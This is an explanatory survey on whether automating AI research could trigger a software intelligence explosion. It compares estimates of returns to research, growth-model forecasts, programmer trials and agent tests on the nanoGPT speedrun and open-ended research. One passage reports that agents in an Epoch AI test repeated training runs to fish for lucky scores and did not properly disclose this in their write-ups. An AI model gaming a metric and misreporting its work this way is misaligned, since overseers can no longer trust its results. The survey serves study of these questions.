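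The long record is good evidence that rising difficulty need not bring stagnation. It is weaker evidence about the effect of better tools alone, because the number of people who could make discoveries was also growing. Crawford counts both as ways of getting better at finding ideas, and their contributions cannot be separated in the historical record. Since the 1930s, American research effort has risen 23-fold and research tools have improved greatly, yet growth has not accelerated. Past progress also depended on ways of finding ideas that kept improving for centuries, so the record is better evidence that continually improving AI could sustain progress than that a single large gain could.

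### What the record already includes

The measured declines already include the effect of better research tools. Clancy gives the example of an industry with 1,000 effective researchers in both 1950 and 2000. Half of its budget goes on equipment, and that half rises from $10 million to $40 million after inflation. The industry's measured research effort is unchanged, but its 500 scientists have four times as much equipment, including many kinds that nobody could buy in 1950.

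Clancy uses this point to answer the objection that nobody should expect exponential progress from a constant number of researchers. Growth models with a β of zero assume that fixed real resources produce a fixed number of innovations, and that the resources available to a given number of researchers grow with the economy. The models therefore don't require the same people with the same tools to make ever larger discoveries. Under these assumptions, constant effort should have been enough for constant percentage growth, but in most fields it was not.

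The underlying difficulty therefore rose faster than the published figures suggest. If better computers and design software made each chip researcher three times as productive between 1971 and 2014, researchers with 1971 tools would have needed 54 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971, not 18 times. Bloom and colleagues likewise note that useful discoveries from other fields would raise measured research productivity in chips.

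One episode in the American record looks roughly like a fixed speed-up. In the 1990s, as companies adopted computers and the internet, productivity growth rose by more than research effort, and research productivity went up slightly for the only time between the 1980s and the 2000s. By the 2000s it was falling again. The economist Robert Gordon regards the fast growth between 1996 and 2004 as a temporary blip. Evidence from a single decade isn't conclusive, because total factor productivity also responds to the business cycle, and the data can't separate the effect of better research tools from that of wider computer use in business. In cancer research, productivity also rose for about ten years before a long decline.

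If research staff stopped growing, AI would have to add about 5 percent a year to research productivity to keep progress from slowing in the American economy, 7 percent in chips and 10 percent in corn breeding. A single doubling of research productivity would offset 13 years of decline in the economy, 10 in chips and 7 in corn breeding.

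## Statistical estimates of returns to research in AI software

The method of Bloom and colleagues can also be used to estimate r, the returns to research, for AI software. This estimate indicates whether progress would speed up by itself if AI did all AI research. Most central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 1.9, on both sides of the threshold of 1, so fairly small changes in the data can reverse the conclusion.

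### Dividing one growth rate by another

Researchers estimate r from the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort, measuring effort by the number of staff, authors or papers. When both efficiency and effort have grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

As in the growth models, the ratio of the two steady rates is λ/β. This ratio equals r if AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

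Tadepalli takes efficiency to grow at a rate of 0.92 a year and staff at leading AI laboratories at 0.86. These are continuously compounded rates, equivalent to 2.5-fold and just under 2.4-fold growth a year. The baseline estimate is therefore

r = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The researchers in this calculation were human, but the ratio also indicates what would happen if AI did the research. Laboratories expanded their staff almost 2.4-fold a year while efficiency grew 2.5-fold. With AI researchers, the efficiency gain would itself make the workforce 2.5 times as large each year, slightly more than the growth needed to sustain that progress.

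By the same measure, the ratio is about 5 for chips and about a third for the American economy.

The shortcut can mislead when growth is not steady. The ratio overstates r if efficiency growth is still slowing after an earlier burst, and understates it if growth is still picking up after a wave of hiring. At recent hiring rates and with λ at 1, about half of the error disappears every ten months. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) consider the shortcut suitable only for rough estimates. Where there are enough data, they prefer statistical models in which efficiency drifts upwards with random fluctuations, and they choose the values of λ and β that make the recorded history most likely.

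### Estimates from chess to language models

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Chess ratings measure the strength of each version, so Erdil and colleagues could trace changes in its efficiency instead of relying on one average growth rate. They estimated r at about 0.83, which would mean progress in self-improving chess software slows down. The data include a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, a technique that owed little to chess research.

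In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare this with results for other kinds of software. Epoch AI, the research group where Erdil and colleagues worked, had estimated r at 1.4 for computer vision. Its central estimates were 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson also roughly estimated r at 4 for algorithms in general, since the typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent.

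Most of these figures cover only the efficiency of training or running a program. Eth and Davidson also allowed for new abilities and for improvements made after a model's main training, each of which might double r, and put r between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing, because past researchers had more computing power for experiments each year.

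Davidson and Thomas Houlden made a more detailed estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) instead used publication records to measure research effort in separate branches of AI. The table compares these estimates with Tadepalli's.

| Source | Data | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 (95%) |
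| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | – | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware (judgment) |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 (judgment) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 (90%) |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 (90%) |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency measures, laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 (95%) |

The central values of r imply very different rates of future progress. Suppose AI does all the research, λ is 1 and software initially improves 2.5-fold a year. If r is 0.83, the growth rate halves in about five years. In the same equations, the growth rate becomes infinite in about five years if r is 1.26, and in just over two years if r is 1.89.

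Several of the estimates also share evidence. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision, and Tadepalli's efficiency figure is partly based on the same record of progress in computer vision. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues. The cluster of values just above 1 is therefore weaker support than the same number of independent studies would be.

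### From returns to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden started with the computer vision estimate and adjusted it for how a future software explosion would differ from past research.

| Consideration | Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
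| Computing power for experiments stops growing | reduced by judgment | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, which offer new easy gains | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting value only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. The doubling for capability, for example, is a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 throughout the calculation gives a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5.

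Davidson and Houlden's forecast needs two more inputs, one of which is the initial speed-up when AI takes over all the research. They assume that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model suggested that software would then improve 10 to 28 times as fast as in 2020–2024. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

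The other input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. They guess that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take between 100 and a million times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. The brain is probably well short of the limit too, because evolution had to work with slow signals, short lives and whatever data a person happens to encounter. Altogether, they allow for 6 to 16 further tenfold improvements in training efficiency. In their model, r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit.

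Thousands of simulations with different inputs gave about a 60 percent chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. A "year of progress" here means what better software and more computing power together achieved in a typical recent year, although the simulated progress comes from software alone.

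The initial speed-up accounts for much of the three-year result. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so making software improve eight times as fast brings four years of progress a year, even without further acceleration. At their median settings, r falls to 1 after training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. By then, software is improving only about a third faster than it was just after the initial speed-up. In this case, the main effect of r is to keep the initial speed-up from fading within the year.

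Ten years of progress in one year would require either a larger initial jump or returns that stay above 1 for much longer. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would take a radically new approach to AI or far more room for improvement than they expect. They have little confidence in the exact numbers and consider the distance to the limit the most uncertain input.

Returns (r) below 1 would not immediately make progress slow. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software after AI takes over the research takes a month. Each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, yet software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

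### Efficiency and capability as separate conditions

The estimates so far treat a better AI model as equivalent to more copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

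Neither efficiency nor capability improvements are enough alone. Efficiency gains without capability gains run into the bottlenecks described earlier. If only capability improves, the chips spread the same amount of work over more tasks. For example, chips that can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers can do no more than 1,000 researchers' work, however many kinds of task those researchers can do.

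Efficiency and capability each have their own returns to research, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1. The returns for efficiency are its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort, or 1.07. The returns for capability instead use the growth rate of the maximum total speed-up. This maximum rises as the share of tasks left to people shrinks.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the share left to people from METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, so the share left to people is the share of working hours spent on tasks longer than the horizon. Tadepalli estimated this share by fitting a curve to the times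 that people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. Beyond four hours, the share falls as a power law with an exponent of 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this to better software and the rest to more computing power, which an explosion on fixed chips could not count on. With an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.61, the capability returns are

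(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / [(1 − 0.61) × 0.86] ≈ 3.45

The top line is the rate at which software progress shrinks the share of work left to people, about 69 percent a year. Jones and Tonetti's figures for American private business imply a rate of 1.7 percent a year. AI research may well be easier to automate than the rest of the economy, but METR's tasks are probably easier to automate than AI research. The tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and need little outside context.

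The power law also relies on very few long tasks. Only 15 of the 96 took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5 hours. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, the exponent drops to 0.52 and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Capability returns also fall to about 1.4 if σ is zero, which means tasks can't replace one another at all. They fall below 1, to about 0.5, only with both changes.

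Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

In 37 percent of the simulations, capability improved fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not. The reverse happened in 7 percent, and in another 7 percent neither improved fast enough. Efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80 percent of the simulations. Tadepalli considers this finding more robust than the share of simulations that ended in an explosion.

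That 49 percent is the share of random draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and Tadepalli does not call it the probability of an explosion. Different ranges would change it. The data are also noisy and describe past AI development, when computing power was growing quickly. The model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely. It also counts AI with better research judgment than any human only as a gain in efficiency, which could lead it to underestimate the chance of an explosion.

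These returns describe what would happen if automation kept advancing at recent rates. Cunningham and colleagues asked instead whether AI already contributes enough to research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measured capability with an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and estimated that each one-point gain would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15 percent for this to happen. A rough calculation from engineers' reported speed-ups suggests that each point has raised productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. This figure is below the threshold, but it has been rising.

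### Whose research counts

Tadepalli's staff figure comes from leading laboratories, mainly OpenAI, which have grown unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT. Across the sector, research and engineering staff grow by only about 23 percent a year. Dividing the same efficiency growth by that rate would give an r of about 4.4. If research effort also includes the computing power laboratories use for experiments, it grows at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and r falls to 0.8.

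Erdil and colleagues describe the same problem in computer chess. Research effort could mean the people working on the best chess programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r.

Laboratories also benefit from ideas they did not fund. Language models, for example, rely on "residual connections", a design developed for computer vision. Ho and Whitfill expect that counting academic work would raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the laboratories. If the two mattered equally and academic research grew at 0.1 a year, total research effort would grow at 0.48 a year, and r would be 1.9.

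*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of the estimates by Erdil and colleagues, warns of the opposite error. The simple model overstates the case for an explosion if progress outside the laboratories produced some of the measured gains. If a third of the efficiency gains came from outside without extra effort by the laboratories, their own work would have raised efficiency at a rate of only 0.61 a year, which gives an r of 0.7. Which correction is right depends on whether the automated researchers would also take over the outside work.

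More fundamentally, the usual measures of effort may not explain progress at all. Erdil and colleagues suggest that any serious measure should at least fit the data better than a model in which effort has no effect. They often found that no available measure passed this test. A precise-looking estimate of r can therefore come from two quantities that happened to grow over the same years.

### How fast software is improving

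Tadepalli's efficiency figure is a weighted average of four estimates, the largest of which is more than ten times the smallest. The last column of the table shows the value of r implied by each estimate alone, assuming research effort grows at 0.86 a year.

| Evidence | Weight | Growth rate a year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
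| Computing power to train language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image-recognition models | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The low figure comes from researchers who retrained older language model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only the remaining factor of 2.6 did not depend on scale. Leaving this estimate out of Tadepalli's average would raise r to about 1.26.

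The scale of computing affects these estimates because computing power and research staff grew together. If a new design is worth more on larger computers, part of its measured benefit comes from buying those computers, and a company with a fixed stock of chips would not get that part again. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this biases existing estimates of r upwards.

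Researchers disagree about the size of the correction. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the input to AI research and people for one third. Assuming that computing power stays fixed and extra thinking can only partly make up for it, they divide r by three, which lowers their estimates to 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden lowered r only from 4 to 3 to account for experiments no longer growing. Had they divided by three instead, their final estimate would have been about 0.5 rather than 1.2. Eth and Davidson think that experiments that need less computing power could make up for some of the loss.

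Most estimates also measure how efficiently AI models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power a trained model uses. Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to efficiency in running models, though that evidence comes from a small set of open models between April 2024 and November 2025. The training records are longer and go back to 2012, but the staff figures begin in late 2022. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen much faster, by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but that includes the effects of cheaper hardware and changes in pricing.

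Including some of the omitted factors would raise r. Chan and colleagues note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better software for using tools. A more capable researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. If so, counting AI researchers understates the gain.

### Far beyond the range of the data

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only research teams that doubled or tripled in a year. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues calculate that one of these companies has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. At that scale, the limits on parallel research that Trammell describes could hold back progress.

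The pace of an explosion also depends on the separate values of λ and β, which are even harder to estimate from these data than their ratio. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three branches of AI to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, if efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. With the same r and a λ of 0.6, the value that Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

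### Experiments that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that further statistical work on the existing records will add little and that researchers should run experiments instead. One such experiment would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and compare how much each team improves a model. If teams with a tenth of the computing power made nearly as much progress, dividing r by three would lower it too much. If they made hardly any, r would probably be well below 1 with a fixed supply of chips, even with millions of AI researchers.

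A related experiment would test whether improvements discovered on small models still work on much larger ones. If most do, AI researchers could rely on trials with small models. The final tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. Statistical studies of published models can't separate the two, but researchers could retrain models with old data and new algorithms, and the other way round. If much of the progress came from better data, and that data had to come from people, a software explosion would be less likely. But AI can already filter data and write new training problems.

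AI companies already have some of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the efficiency figures should come first. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress ended in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent.

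## Controlled tests of AI tools and research agents

Experiments can show how fast a field would have advanced without its tools, which historical records can't. Researchers give similar work to people with and without AI, or set an AI agent a problem that people have already worked on, and compare the results. Most of these experiments measure the speed-up at one date, and only a few give any sign of whether it lasts.

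### Trials with programmers

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source programmers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The trial covered 16 programmers and 246 tasks (*AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, 2026). Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The result applies to the tools available that spring, before agents that write and test code by themselves came into wide use.

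METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which started in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and by 4 percent for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

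METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that took two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Leaving out a few such jobs can make the measured saving much too low. If AI saves 10 percent of the time on nine 10-hour tasks and cuts a 20-hour task to two hours, it saves about 25 percent overall, but a trial without the 20-hour task would show a saving of only 10 percent.

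The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably put off some of the people who most disliked working without AI. Programmers who ran several agents at once couldn't reliably say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) concluded in a progress report for the same month that newer AI models do bring "material acceleration", but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it. In July, METR (2026) still said that an accurate trial of researchers' productivity would be very difficult to run. It instead cited people's own estimates of their gains, which were about twofold in one survey and fourfold in another, and advised great caution about both.

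Programming is only part of research, so even a reliable estimate of how much AI speeds up programming would overstate how much it speeds up research as a whole. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, cutting that half by 18 percent makes the research about 10 percent faster.

The trials provide little evidence about whether the gain lasts. Taken literally, the results show AI's effect on speed improving by a factor of about 1.45 between the first trial and the returning programmers' results in the second. That would be rapid growth, but the confidence intervals overlap and six of the 16 programmers did not return. The tools had also changed in the meantime. METR would have had to give people the same version both times to learn how long one tool's benefit lasts.

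### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, give a reason to expect that any one generation of agents will eventually have nothing more to contribute. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can't reach the upper branches. It may find low apples that people have missed, but once it has picked every apple within reach, running it longer or buying a second robot of the same height achieves nothing.

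Suppose agents can reach a share h of the possible improvements to a program, while people can eventually find all of them. The share still to be found is then

remaining = h · e^(−aX − bY) + (1 − h) · e^(−aX)

where X is spending on people, Y is spending on agents, and a and b are the rates at which each finds improvements. (The paper's own symbol for h is λ.) The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can.

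As an example, take a team with a fixed monthly budget, h at 0.5, a at 0.1 a month and b at 1, so agents find the improvements within their reach ten times as fast as people do. The team should start with agents, because they are cheaper, and go back to people when the next dollar would achieve equally much either way. That happens when spending on agents reaches

Y = (1/b) · ln[h(b − a) / ((1 − h)a)]

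which here is the logarithm of 9, or 2.2 months' budget. By then the agents have found eight ninths of what they can reach, and 56 percent of all the improvements remain. People alone would have needed 5.9 months to get that far, so the team has gained 3.7 months. Spending another 2.2 months' budget on agents would lower the remaining share by only five percentage points, compared with 44 for the first.

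The table compares this with a tool that permanently doubles the people's productivity. It shows the share of improvements still to be found.

| Month | People only | Agents first, then people | People with doubled productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 57% | 67% |
| 6 | 55% | 38% | 30% |
| 12 | 30% | 21% | 9% |
| 24 | 9% | 6% | 0.8% |

Agents look like the better investment for the first three and a half months. After that, their lead over people alone stays at 3.7 months, while the lead from doubled productivity keeps growing.

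In the long run, one generation of agents achieves less than a fixed speed-up. Cunningham and Shetty show how to convert apples into a technology level that fits the idea production function. If β is 1, the level is proportional to the total amount of research done, so a fixed speed-up of 2 makes the technology twice as advanced as it would have been, however long the research continues. The agents in the example instead add a fixed 5.9 months of human work, which raises the technology level by 59 percent if people have done ten months of work, but by only 6 percent if they have done a hundred.

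The result changes if better agents arrive regularly. Suppose a new generation arrives every six months and brings half of the remaining improvements within reach. In each six-month period, the team spends 2.2 months' budget on agents and 3.8 on people, and makes as much progress as people alone would in 9.7 months, equivalent to a fixed speed-up of 1.6. If each generation cleared a larger share than the last, the speed-up would grow. Cunningham and Shetty expect the jumps to be hard to see in practice, because companies release models so often that overall progress looks smooth.

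In AI research, the apples can also make the robot taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that the height of the next generation rises in proportion to the improvements found so far, once these pass a minimum. If k is the extra height gained per improvement and f is the number of improvements per unit of height just above the agents' current reach, the jumps sustain themselves when

k · f > 1

Suppose the first jump raises the agents' reach by 10 units. If k · f is 0.8, the next jumps are 8, 6.4 and 5.1 units, and the total never exceeds 50. If k · f is 1.2, the next jumps are 12, 14.4 and 17.3 units, and they keep growing. The threshold at k · f = 1 resembles the one at r = 1 in the growth models, but f can vary with height. AI research could therefore accelerate through a stretch with many improvements and stall at one with few.

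The paper presents this last part as a proof of concept, and nobody has measured k or f. The model also assumes that finding one improvement never makes another easier to find.

### Evidence from the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR (2026) graded each record on a four-level scale by how hard its idea would have been to think of. The official history credits four records to AI agents working with a human contributor, and all of these fell in the lower two grades. One agent discovered that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. The deepest human contribution was Muon, a new training method that reduced the time by 21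 percent and that developers later used for much larger models.

METR points out that four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, since a random sample of recent human records would look much the same. Shallower ideas can also produce large gains. Contributions in the lower two grades made training about 21 times as fast, out of a total speed-up of 31-fold.

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a similar training program and keeps the changes that help. Cunningham and Shetty report that it tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together made training a model to the level of GPT-2 about 11 percent faster. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but he did not regard them as groundbreaking research. This is consistent with AI finding easy improvements that people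 have missed. A single two-day run can't show whether the gains were about to stop.

In a July study, METR tested directly for the flattening. It ran six AI models on the speedrun, starting from the March 2026 record, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days on computing and on the model itself. For a human comparison, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. Their recollections, together with an estimate from an AI judge that read the code, suggested that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, for each 1 percent cut in training time.

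The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, found no improvements that held up when retested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made training about 1 percent faster and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, roughly the size of one or two human contributions. Most agents gained quickly and then slowed sharply. For each agent, METR reports the budget at which people would have achieved the same gain for the same money, which was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Above that budget, people achieve more for the same money. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60 percent of Opus 4.8's, and rejected the rest as too brittle.

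These thresholds depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people needed only $1,000 for each 1 percent, both would fall below $200, and if they needed $10,000, both would rise to between $9,000 and $15,000. Wasteful experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of the agents' runs. METR thinks less waste would make the gains come earlier but not make them much larger.

Surprisingly, the labor cost of each further 1 percent improvement in the same study barely changed as training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, which implies a β close to zero. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and the AI judge's estimates of human effort agreed poorly with what contributors remembered. Earlier in the contest, when contributors were mostly copying published methods, each 1 percent improvement cost only about $200.

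The AI company Prime Intellect ran agents on another version of the contest, which counts training steps instead of minutes. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, and the better one got down to 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. The company then tested 18 models without internet access. The models started from a version that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human claim at the time was 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed, based on the August 2026 results in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*.

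| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed in the end | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |

Returns diminished over time. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, took almost eight more days to match the gain of its first day, though it was still finding improvements late in the run. Newer models got further than older ones. The numbers are noisy because Prime Intellect continued only the most promising run of each model, and after a day, two runs of the same model typically differed by about 8 percent of the gap.

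Prime Intellect's agents closed 82 percent of a gap and METR's made training 1.5 percent faster, but these results aren't directly comparable because the agents had different starting points. METR's began at a recent record, while Prime Intellect's began well behind the best known result, where methods already in the research literature could still help. No run produced a fundamentally new method. METR's judge estimated that in the speedrun, an original idea takes people about eight times as much work per 1 percent speed-up as a borrowed one, so catching up is much easier than moving ahead.

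### Research without a score to follow

An agent in the speedrun can test any idea within minutes and has an exact measure of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that required more originality. Agents had to invent a new way to improve a language model after its main training, and Epoch AI compared the result with a recent human-invented method that the agents had never seen. In that method, described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model rereads its own attempt at a problem together with feedback, such as an error message, and uses both to correct itself.

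Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. With training time held equal, it achieved 15 percent, apparently by reusing older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither described this properly in its write-up. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check every result for such problems, the time this takes becomes another bottleneck.

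Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data but still fell short of its result. This suggests that carrying out the idea was difficult, not just coming up with it. However, the test used only one human invention, and most human researchers might also struggle to match a published method of a leading laboratory's standard. The low scores show that the agents could not match a good discovery on demand, but they don't measure how much the agents would speed up an ordinary research team.

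Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate allowance for experiments. On a conference scale from 1 to 6, the graders gave its papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

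The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' initial ideas were similar to the human authors' ideas, but the agents rejected the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction.

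More money would not have helped much, because the agents left about 60 percent of their budgets unspent. An agent like this could still save a researcher time, but only on the engineering. One speedrun contributor told METR that a record had taken about 25 hours, including about 20 spent looking for the idea. If an agent had done the other five hours of work instantly, the contributor would have been only 1.25 times as fast.

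The study was limited to two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They did not test Opus 5 or Fable 5, which did much better than Opus 4.8 in the speedrun. The newest models still fall short on some professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in November, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

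### From the easiest open problems to famous ones

In spring 2026, mathematics seemed to fit the apple-picking model well. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who said AI had been good at going through a long list of open problems and "knocking off the easiest". AI had helped solve about fifty of the problems posed by Paul Erdős, and about six hundred remained unsolved. Tao compared the tools to machines in a mountain range that can jump two metres, high enough to clear the lowest walls. He thought the next big advance in AI might let them clear a few more.

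The problems that AI solved over the following months were much harder. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, which OpenAI (2026) published alongside *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also settles other central conjectures in every dimension, including the Kakeya conjecture, which human mathematicians had settled in three dimensions only the year before.

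In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). The fastest possible method for multiplying two very large n-by-n tables of numbers therefore takes about n^2.25 steps. Decades of human work had lowered the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers had expected the answer to be 2.

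AI could clearly solve harder mathematics problems by the autumn than it could in the spring. Specialists had worked on these problems for decades, so Tao's description of AI in the spring no longer fitted. The apple-picking model allows each generation of AI to reach higher than the last, but does not predict how much higher. It also defines a low apple as any problem an agent can solve, so it can explain any success after the fact unless someone measures difficulty independently, for example by how long a problem has been open.

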